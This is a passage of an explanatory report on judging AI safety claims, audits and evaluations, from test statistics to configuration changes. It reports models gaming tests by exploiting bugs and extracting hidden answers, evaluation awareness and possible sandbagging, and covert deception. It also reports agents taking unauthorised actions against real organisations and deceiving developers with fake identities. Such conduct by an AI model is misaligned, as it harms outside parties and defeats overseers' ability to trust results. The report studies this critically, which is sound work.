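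Delve denied this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* said that Delve issues no reports and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and reach their own conclusions. It also said that similar wording is normal because companies use the same standards, and that Delve's pre-written documents were only starting points for customers to edit. Its chief executive later apologised to customers for the inconvenience and admitted that the company had fallen short of its own standards. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik said that Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering customers free re-audits and halting automation that interacted with audits. He also accused the anonymous author of stealing data to run a smear campaign.

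The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) adds that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator dropped Delve from its directory. None of this is a finding by a court or regulator. Kaushik's changes suggest that some of the auditors weren't good enough, which is much less serious than inventing evidence. Wispr Flow, one of Delve's clients, then audited itself and found gaps between its policies and its practice, but a company with an honest auditor could have such gaps too.

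Delve has a point about similar wording, since two companies can properly have the same rule about passwords, but it is harder to see why they would need identical tests. In May 2026 the AICPA warned about this without accusing any company by name. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, firms that don't design their work around each client's risks may end up with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures, and such work breaches professional standards. The AICPA told the accountants who review other firms' work that one file is often not enough to reveal the problem, and that if they suspect it, they may need to compare several, often about five.

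A customer normally has just one report, which makes copying hard to spot. Accounting firms in the AICPA's programme are peer reviewed only once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). A customer can still look up the firm's licence and latest peer review, and check that the tests described in the report fit the company's systems. AI companies that rely on such reports in their marketing have reason to do the same. Bland, a Delve client that builds AI agents for phone calls, hired an independent auditor to review its materials after the allegations appeared.

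### The invented company's certificate

Suppose the invented developer's certificate is genuine and in date, comes from an accredited certifier, and has the scope statement "development and operation of AI software". The developer can then accurately say that its AI management system is certified to ISO/IEC 42001. The scope covers the work that produced the assistant, so the certificate is relevant to a customer who wants to know whether the company has an orderly process for handling risk.

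The certificate doesn't support the claim "certified safe", because the certifier examined the company's procedures and reached no conclusion about the assistant's answers. Putting the phrase on the assistant's sales page makes it more misleading, because customers will take it to describe the product, an impression ISO/IEC 17021-1 is meant to prevent. The developer would probably be breaking its contract with the certifier, and a customer could complain to the certifier.

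The later model update and the addition of web browsing don't necessarily affect the certificate, since a management system is supposed to handle changes to products. At the next surveillance audit, the auditor might ask whether the developer assessed the risks of web browsing before switching it on. If the developer didn't, the auditor could record a failure to follow procedure. Someone would still have to test the assistant to find out whether browsing had made it less safe.

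## Judging whether the tests support the conclusion

The invented developer's only evidence about how its assistant behaves is the evaluator's test of 300 harmful prompts, with no recorded failures. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends treating a safety evaluation like any other scientific experiment and asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports.

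### What a clean run of tests can show

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of the requests of some kind. It answers one such request safely with probability 1 − p, and n independent requests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long run without a failure is very unlikely. By the usual convention, a failure rate is ruled out "at 95% confidence" if it would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that n clean trials leave open is therefore the value of p for which

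(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 trials this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

With 300 prompts, the formula gives a failure rate of up to 1%. If customers send the assistant 10 million similar requests, up to about 100,000 harmful answers would be consistent with the evaluator's result. The true number could also be far lower, or even zero, and the test can't determine which.

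| Prompts, with no failures | Highest failure rate left open | Harmful answers in 10 million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 7.8% | Up to about 780,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | Up to about 300,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | Up to about 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Up to about 30,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Up to about 1,000 |

To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 requests, an evaluator would need about 30,000 trials with no failures. Few evaluators run that many, and for many purposes they don't need to. A 1% failure rate may be tolerable when the failure is a tactless remark, but not when it is instructions for making a nerve agent.

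Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* (2026), written for researchers who apply for its grants, asks for at least 1,000 items in a test of single questions and at least 100 in a test of complex conversations. Even if a model passed every item, the results would be consistent with failure rates of about 0.3% and 3%, respectively. Tests of these sizes are large enough to find common faults and compare models, but too small to show that a serious failure is rare.

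### Random prompts and determined attackers

The formula assumes that the evaluator drew the prompts at random from the requests the claim is about, and that each trial is independent of the others. But evaluators usually write prompts themselves or collect them from earlier research, and many prompts may be variations on one idea. If the 300 prompts were 30 ideas worded in ten ways each, the evaluator might have learned little more than from 30 trials, which cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 10%.

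The assumption holds even less well for attackers, because they choose their requests and can keep trying until they get a harmful answer. If a model fails on 1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attackers also learn from each refusal and share what works. Once one finds a reliable method, the failure rate for everyone who uses it may be close to 100%, even if the model rarely fails on an evaluator's list.

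For this reason, some researchers measure a safeguard by how much it would cost to defeat it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks models by the estimated cost of reliably jailbreaking them into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A buyer worried about misuse will probably learn more from such an estimate than from the share of prompts a model refused. But the estimate depends on which attacks the researchers tried, and someone else may find a cheaper one.

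A developer can also undermine the statistics without any attacker. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* makes this criticism of the process Anthropic described for Claude 4, in which the company ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of the model and used the results to guide training. If a developer keeps training until the model passes and then releases it, the released model is bound to pass. The result is then no longer an independent check, just as a driving test would mean little if learners could practise the exact route until they passed. nostalgebraist infers that Anthropic stops training on this basis, but Anthropic didn't say so. The invented developer's customers would still want to know whether the developer had seen the 300 prompts beforehand.

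### The 37 jailbreaks in the Claude test

The formula also applies to Holistic AI's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude resisted all 37 jailbreaks and gave no unsafe answers to 200 other prompts. Holistic AI reported this as "100% resistance". With 37 trials, the true rate of successful jailbreaks could be as high as 7.8%, or about one in 13. For all 237 prompts together, the upper bound on the rate of unsafe answers is about 1.3%.

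Even these bounds are probably too generous. The tests used known jailbreaks, such as "Do Anything Now", which according to Lazzaro pushes a model to go beyond its ethical guidelines. Developers can train models to resist known jailbreaks, so the ones tested are not a random sample of what attackers will invent.

Some of the other 200 prompts may not have been harmful requests. When the same firm tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 later that month, it used 37 jailbreaks, 100 harmful prompts and 100 benign ones that touched on harmful topics, according to Axios' *Threat spotlight* (2025). If the Claude test had the same mix, only 100 of its prompts were plainly harmful requests, and the bound for those is about 3%.

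Claude's lead over OpenAI's o1 was small. Both resisted all 37 jailbreaks, and o1 gave five unsafe answers to the 237 prompts while Claude gave none. If the two models were equally likely to fail, all five failures would come from the same model about one time in 16. This suggests Claude was safer, but researchers wouldn't usually treat it as firm evidence. Claude's lead over two other models was much too large to be luck, since DeepSeek R1 blocked only 12 of the 37 jailbreaks and Grok-3 only one.

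DeepSeek R1 failed 25 jailbreaks and gave 27 unsafe answers in total. If the total includes the jailbreaks, R1 gave only two unsafe answers to the 200 prompts that weren't jailbreaks, fewer than o1's five. Those prompts would then have done little to distinguish a weakly protected model from a well-protected one.

Holistic AI told businesses that they could deploy Claude "with confidence", but its results support only the narrower claim that Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted 37 known jailbreaks and did much better on them than two of its three rivals.

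### Does the test match the use?

Adding prompts tightens the bound only for the kind of request tested. An evaluator could send 30,000 questions about explosives and learn nothing about how an assistant responds to a suicidal teenager. Social scientists use the term *construct validity* for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

*When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, describes their review of more than 400 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. About half of the benchmark papers lacked a clear definition of what was being measured. The vast majority departed from best practice in at least one of the five areas reviewed. A benchmark for "harmlessness" is of little use to a buyer who can't find out which harms it includes.

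Another common problem is that a test measures several abilities at once. For example, many benchmarks require answers in a particular computer format, and a model that handles the format badly will look incapable of the task itself. In a test for dangerous abilities, this mistake would be falsely reassuring. A model might be able to carry out a cyberattack but score zero because its answer was in the wrong format.

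The review covered published research benchmarks, so it doesn't show how often developers' private safety tests have the same faults. Bean and colleagues point out that researchers have moved from measuring simple things, such as recognising handwritten digits, to measuring vague ones like "reasoning", and they are fairly optimistic that the methods will catch up.

Developers have acknowledged similar problems. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on evaluations that somebody built. A customer could easily take the phrase to mean the model causes less harm in use, which follows only if the evaluations are good.

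Anthropic warns in particular against relying on refusal rates. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that a model refusing every question about suicide would score well on a refusal test but fail to direct anyone to human help. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones. Holistic AI classified Claude's answers only as safe or unsafe, so its figures don't show whether Claude also refused reasonable questions.

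A test that uses only single prompts can also miss harm that develops over a conversation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's example of a user who gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a widowed relative. Each question looks harmless alone. Anthropic suggests having a second AI model play the user and reply to the tested model, which fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

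If the invented evaluator sent each of its 300 prompts in a separate conversation, the result wouldn't cover this risk. The evaluator could instead run 300 simulated multi-turn conversations, which would cost more but be much closer to how people use an assistant.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that, for the gravest risks, evaluators should measure what people can do with a model as well as what the model does alone. They want developers to report "harmful capability uplift", which is how much a model increases a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. A model's answers to dangerous questions might look alarming but give an attacker little extra help, because anyone can find the same facts in a library. Another model might refuse every openly dangerous question and still save an attacker weeks of work on the harmless-looking steps.

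An Anthropic exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 came closer to this. Teams used the model on biological and chemical scenarios, and 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. These are participants' opinions, though. Comparing these teams with similar ones that worked without the model would measure more directly how much it helped.

### Effort, time and access

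The less effort an evaluator puts into bringing out a model's dangerous abilities, the safer the model looks. This work is called *elicitation*, and it can include giving the model better tools, clearer instructions, more attempts or extra training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds. For example, a test in which a model breaks into a server shows that it can do so, but if the model fails, a more skilled evaluator might still get it to succeed.

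Scores can change greatly when other researchers redo a test. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* cites a set of hacking tests from Meta on which the success rate rose from 5% to 100% when other researchers redid the work. It also cites a model with a reported score of 0.21 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and says METR obtained 0.51 for the same model. A developer that published only the lower numbers would have reported real results, but readers would have badly underestimated the models' abilities.

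Developers who claim that "outside experts found no dangerous abilities" therefore need to explain how hard the experts tried. *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that developers state and justify the assumptions behind safety arguments based on evaluations. One such assumption would be that the evaluators' methods were at least as good as those of people who might misuse the model. A developer might find this assumption hard to justify after a ten-day test.

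An evaluator given ten working days may have to spend some of them learning the developer's system, fixing software problems and writing the report. Malicious users, of whom there may be thousands, can keep trying for as long as the model is available. More time does not guarantee a better test, but an evaluator can reasonably conclude only so much from a very short test that finds no problems.

Access matters too, although evaluators don't need the deepest access for every question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how well a simulated auditor performed with different combinations of access, data and compute. Access was how far into the model's network the auditor could see, data was the number of queries it could make, and compute was the size of the small neural network it used to analyse the responses.

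| Audit task | Models tested | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and more computing power |
| Detect that a developer has reported the model's answer to a different question | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the model's internal layers |
| Detect when a model is lying | Four large language models | The first layer of internal access, with modest help from data and computing power |

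An auditor could sometimes make up for limited access with more queries or computing power. An auditor with only API access might do a good study of bias if the developer allowed enough queries, but it would still be at a disadvantage in detecting manipulated evidence. Goyal and colleagues also found that extra access didn't always help the auditor recognise kinds of lies it hadn't trained on.

Two of the three tasks used small models that the researchers had built themselves, and the simulated auditor learned from examples with known answers, which real evaluators of frontier models seldom have. The results are therefore more useful for deciding which resources to ask for than for predicting how many queries a real audit needs. They still show that a developer's statement about access is incomplete unless it gives the number of queries and the computing power the evaluator had.

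Deep access matters most when a model may be hiding something. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only API access didn't. They also note that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. The researchers could study records of the model's past behavior, but couldn't test how it would behave in different circumstances.

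### Who decides what counts as a failure?

The number of failures in a test depends on how evaluators score the answers. People can't read hundreds of thousands of responses, so evaluators often use another AI model to grade them. Anthropic warns that such graders may miss harmful information or give higher scores to longer answers or to models from the same company. According to Business Standard, a grader might rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even though harmful instructions follow.

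A grader that misses harmful answers weakens the statistical bound. If the hypothetical evaluator's grader caught only half of them, 300 answers with no recorded failures would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2%, instead of 1%. Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts. Holistic AI did something similar in the Claude test, where people checked the automated classifications.

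A developer can explain in one sentence how it scored a test. Anthropic writes on its Transparency Hub that it ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. Readers can see the sample size and decide how much to trust the grader.

Readers can also judge a test better if the developer says in advance which result would change its decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 didn't cross the company's next threshold for biological risk, but complains that Anthropic didn't explain how high a score would have crossed it. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the model passed comfortably or nearly failed.

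METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on a scoring rule. METR wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. But the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbade. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

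| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left it with no data for several of its longest and most informative tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. A developer could quote the first figure to suggest that the model's abilities are limited, or the last to advertise how capable it is. Either quotation would be accurate but would badly mislead readers about what METR had learned.

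METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research weren't significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that the model wouldn't make fully automated AI research possible. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. OpenAI could fairly cite this conclusion if it also mentioned the evidence behind it and METR's note about its independence, but it couldn't present the time horizon as proof.

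Cheating doesn't always make such a difference. In a revision to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model had reached 11 answers on BrowseComp, a test of web research, in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, the model still got eight right, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Readers know the effect was small because Anthropic looked for the problem and published the correction.

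### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and behave differently as a result. People often behave better when they know they are being watched, and if a model does the same, a reassuring result may show only how it acts during a test.

The best-documented example comes from a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines "covert actions" as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. The researchers trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against such behaviour, then tested them in more than 180 environments that differed from those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

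This is roughly a thirtyfold improvement, but the training also made the models more aware that they were being tested. When the researchers removed thoughts about being evaluated from the models' written reasoning, the models took more covert actions, and when they inserted such thoughts, the models took fewer. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognizing the tests.

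The training also seemed to help less in chats representative of how people use ChatGPT, where it reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautions that it measured these rates with a different method, so they aren't directly comparable with the others, and that it didn't fully understand why the improvement was smaller. A developer could truthfully advertise a thirtyfold reduction in covert actions in its tests, but customers would probably expect a similar reduction in their own use, which the study doesn't support.

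Evaluation awareness has also led outside reviewers to discount favourable results. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how likely the company's alignment assessment was to catch bad behaviour. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

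Anthropic has said that its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company's 2026 risk report adds that a model could "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release. Anthropic has tried to make its tests more realistic by building them from real internal records, but it has no perfect way to measure how often the models notice they are being tested.

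Knowing it is being tested doesn't always make a model look better than it is. *How we measure alignment* describes an OpenAI study of models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test as well as the task. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI had expected the opposite, and its experiments suggest that a model's guess about a test's purpose may help explain the gap. If a model recognised a test, the result is therefore less reliable, but readers may not know whether it makes the model look better or worse than it is.

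Better results could be a reason for more concern. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model showed much less bad behaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR says evaluators can't determine whether it had through ordinary tests before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

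### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which would let a developer tell customers how far they can rely on an audit's conclusion. The levels depend on how much the auditors checked for themselves and how much of the company they examined. The last column below gives an example of the wording each level would justify if the findings were favourable.

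| Level | What the auditors do | What the developer could say |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system | "Auditors examined this system, relying largely on information we gave them, and agreed with this specific claim" |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company | "Auditors examined our systems and how we manage risk, and checked important information themselves" |
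| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and assess the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | "Auditors directly checked the systems and practices that matter to this claim across our company" |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | "Auditors confirmed this claim and ruled out the possibility that we had materially deceived them" |

None of these statements contains the word "safe" on its own, because even at AAL-4 the auditors would be confirming particular claims.

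Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They see AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible because of technical and organisational obstacles, so a developer that claimed either level would need to explain how it had overcome them.

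The scheme is a proposal, and no official body decides which level an audit has reached. A developer could label a superficial review AAL-2, so customers would still need to see what the auditors examined. The hypothetical evaluator would probably fall short of AAL-1, because it had only API access and no internal information to check the developer's claims against.

### Are weak tests still worth reporting?

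A developer might reply that nobody can meet all these demands. Every test uses a limited sample, testers can always try harder, and no one can prove that a model didn't recognise the test. If imperfect results didn't count, developers would have little reason to publish them, and customers would know even less.

Imperfect tests still give customers useful information. In OpenAI's study of metagaming, models that scored better on the test also tended to behave better in real use, even though the test didn't predict exactly how often they would misbehave. Grok-3 blocked only one of Holistic AI's 37 jailbreaks, which was enough to show that it was easy to manipulate, although 37 were too few to show that Claude was secure. Even in a small test, a single confirmed failure can be decisive. For example, an evaluator that gets a model to produce working instructions for a weapon has shown that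 the model can do so.

So the objection is a good reason to publish imperfect tests, but it doesn't justify drawing a stronger conclusion than the tests support. Barnett and Thiergart similarly call evaluations valuable but advise against relying on them as the main way of ensuring that AI is safe. The harder a conclusion is to establish by testing, the more other evidence a developer needs, such as monitoring of real use or an explanation of why the model couldn't do serious damage even if it misbehaved.

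A customer comparing several assistants might find the hypothetical developer's result useful, especially if the evaluator had sent all of them the same 300 prompts. To call its assistant "safe", the developer would at least have to say which harms it means and how often they might still occur.

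## Checking that the tested version is the one in use

The invented developer's evaluator tested a pre-release version of the assistant. The developer has since updated the model and let it browse the web. If these changes affected how the assistant behaves, today's customers could learn little from even an excellent test of the earlier version.

### What can differ

The table lists the main parts of a deployed configuration. A change to any of them can make the product safer or less safe than the system the evaluators tested.

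| Part | The product may be safer than the test suggests if... | It may be less safe if... |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Later training removed faults that the evaluators found | Later training introduced a fault or undid an earlier repair |
| Fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose) | The developer trained the model to refuse more dangerous requests | Training for a harmless purpose weakened the model's refusals |
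| System prompt | The instructions make the model ask before spending money or sending messages | The instructions push the model to finish tasks without asking |
| Tools | The product lacks tools that the evaluators gave the model | A new tool exposes the model to hostile web pages or lets it act on its mistakes |
| Filters | The product's filters block answers that the evaluators saw | The developer relaxed a filter after users complained about refusals |
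| Reasoning budget (how much the model can work through before answering) | Extra reasoning helps the model notice a trick | Extra reasoning lets the model finish a harmful task that used to be too hard |

A developer that fine-tunes a model for coding can't assume that its other answers will stay the same. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, trained a small Llama model on computer code and compared how it continued Wikipedia passages before and after. Their statistical test could usually detect a difference after only 42 training steps, though the difference wasn't necessarily harmful.

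A system prompt can change one model's behavior much more than another's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of the company's models in simulated workplaces with many opportunities to go wrong. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a "confirmation policy", the instructions that tell an agent when to get the user's approval. Users get these instructions by default. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but GPT-6 Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Astra leaked data slightly more often with the policy (4.5%) than without it (4.3%), though the difference may well be chance.

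The reasoning budget especially affects tests of dangerous abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in mid-2026 that evaluators usually cap the computing power an agent can use. AISI found that raising the cap changes both the measured ability and how fast the best models appear to be improving. A reassuring result under a low cap may therefore not hold for customers who can pay for more computing power.

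Even a single system card can include results from several configurations. OpenAI ran many of Astra's safety tests without the product's outer safeguards, ran the tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place, and gave the security firm Gray Swan a checkpoint with safeguards enabled. OpenAI also warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. A reader who wants a result that applies to the released product has to check which configuration each test used.

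### Cases from 2024 and 2025

OpenAI has been fairly open about giving evaluators unfinished models. It told the Future of Life Institute in a questionnaire that outside assessors of o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025, received "early checkpoints, as well as the final launch candidate models". AISI also received an early version of the safeguards. OpenAI listed three kinds of access: to models with the normal filters, to models with filters disabled, and to a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse requests.

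A finding about o3 could therefore have come from any of several combinations of checkpoint and safeguards. Results from a launch candidate are good evidence about the released model, since the two are probably very similar, but results from an early checkpoint are weaker evidence. A customer reading "external experts tested o3" couldn't tell which checkpoint produced a particular result.

The best-known discrepancy over o3 concerned its mathematical ability. In December 2024 OpenAI said the model could solve over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, when other models managed less than 2%. When the public version came out four months later, Epoch AI measured its score at about 10%. According to BusinessGhana, OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing power, and it may have tested on a different set of problems (180, compared with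 290 in a later edition). ARC Prize, a foundation that had benchmarked the December version, said that the public o3 was "a different model" tuned for chat, and that every setting available to the public used less computing power than the version it had tested.

OpenAI hadn't invented the result. Its December figures included a lower score that matched Epoch's, and a member of its staff explained that it had optimised the public model for speed and practical use. But people who remembered only "over 25%" would have expected too much of the public model. In a test of dangerous abilities, a gap in this direction would be less worrying, because if the stronger, tested version couldn't help build a weapon, the weaker, public one probably couldn't either. It would be dangerous if the public got a stronger version than the one tested.

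Meta had a similar problem in April 2025, when it promoted Llama 4 Maverick with a high ranking on LMArena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. It mentioned this in its launch material, but many readers missed it. Meta later admitted that it had given developers a different version, according to BusinessGhana. The released version ranked about 30 places lower when LMArena added it. The two versions had nearly the same name, so a customer who checked only the name would not have noticed the difference.

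A product can also change after launch without changing its name. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later said that the results of its standard tests and a trial with some users had looked good. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured flattery. So an updated model can pass all of the developer's old tests and still have a new fault that they don't detect.

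### Tests with the safeguards switched off

By 2026 outside evaluators were often testing models in configurations unavailable to ordinary customers. In August OpenAI (2026) described two sets of hacking tests, by AISI and the security firm Irregular, in which its models had reached beyond the test environment. OpenAI stressed that such tests use lowered safeguards to measure what a model can do, "not how models ordinarily behave in publicly available deployments".

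AISI asked AI agents to break into a simulated network. It gave them live internet access to download tools and switched off the classifiers (automatic filters) that normally block hacking. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of its two actions, Sol made a server carrying attack code reachable from the public internet, though the setup didn't work. In Irregular's test, the models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. One model then attacked a real website whose address happened to match the fictional target's.

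OpenAI is right that these weren't tests of its public product. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* also notes that neither model in AISI's incident was on sale in the configuration tested. But the missing classifiers explain only why nothing blocked Sol's actions, not why Sol attempted them. Unclear instructions may be part of the reason, since AISI hadn't told the agents what they could and couldn't do on the internet. The result is therefore relevant to customers who give an agent internet access and vague instructions.

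In September AISI published tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, again with the classifiers off, but this time entirely in simulation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did. In some of these attacks, Astra used fake identities to deceive software developers. AISI thought Astra might try this outside a simulation, but cautioned that noticing signs of being in one might have changed its behaviour. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block such behaviour.

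OpenAI's own tests had ranked the two models in the opposite order. In one test, OpenAI placed tempting but forbidden targets around very hard hacking problems. It reports that Sol attacked those targets in 55.4% of attempts and Astra never did. OpenAI and AISI had both removed the cyber safeguards, so these probably don't explain the disagreement. But the scenarios were different, and AISI may have tested a different checkpoint. OpenAI acknowledges that its result is limited evidence about other tasks. It could accurately say that Astra stayed within bounds better than Sol in this test, but to claim that Astra respects limits better in general, it would need to account for AISI's finding.

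AISI's hardest test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted weakness. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, and that AISI says the result shows the minimum the model can do. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many differences between the test and an attack on a real company. AISI had disabled the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error in the network gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

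According to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public model has stricter protections against hacking, with an extra security review for customers who want wider access. The reply is relevant, but AISI's result still matters. If someone gets past the filters, steals the weights or persuades OpenAI to grant wider access, they would get roughly the ability that AISI measured.

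These tests don't measure how often the public product would help with such an attack. To find that out, an evaluator would also have to attack the released filters. AISI had switched off OpenAI's safeguards for its work on Zero Energy, so OpenAI couldn't cite that work as evidence that the safeguards are effective, and a critic couldn't cite it as evidence that any subscriber can break into a well-defended company. Evaluators who test only with the filters on may find no problems with a very dangerous model and learn little about what would happen if a filter failed.

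### Does a change end the claim?

Developers change their products constantly, and repeating every test after every change would be impractical. Correcting a spelling mistake in a menu, for example, doesn't call for a new biosecurity assessment. But a developer that decides case by case whether to retest, after advertising a good result, will be tempted to conclude that each change is too small to matter. It can avoid this by deciding in advance which changes will trigger new tests.

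| Trigger | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Any new training of the model | The full set of safety tests, since the effects may spread |
| A new tool or wider permissions | Tests that use the tool, including hostile content and mistaken actions |
| A relaxed filter | Attempts to get the harmful answers that the filter used to block |
| A new system prompt | Tests of the behaviour that the old instructions controlled |
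| A larger reasoning budget | Tests of dangerous abilities, at the new limit |
| A new kind of user, such as children | Tests designed for those users |
| An incident or a newly published attack | The old product, because the earlier tests may have missed something |

Small changes can also add up, so a developer should set a date for retesting even if nothing on the list happens.

To compare two versions of a model, a developer should keep the old one and run both on the same questions, with the same grader and settings. If it compares last year's published score with a new one, it can't tell whether a difference comes from the model or the grader. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier system cards generally aren't comparable with newer ones, because its policies, graders and test questions change over time.

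It also needs enough questions. Suppose the old version gives a harmful answer to 1% of requests and the new one to 2%. The number of trials needed for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning that if the versions were equally safe, the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives

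n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Trials needed for each version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 1% | 5% | About 280 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 23,500 |

With 300 trials per version, the chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 2% is less than one in five. A model's rate of harmful answers could therefore double, and its developer could still truthfully report "no significant difference" after a small test. To prevent this, the developer should decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable and run enough trials to test whether the versions differ by more than that, as Singh proposes for compressed models. Using the same questions for both versions can reduce the number of trials needed, because differences in difficulty between questions then largely cancel out.

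Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Broadly, this is a change to the system's intended purpose, or a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment and documentation don't count as substantial.

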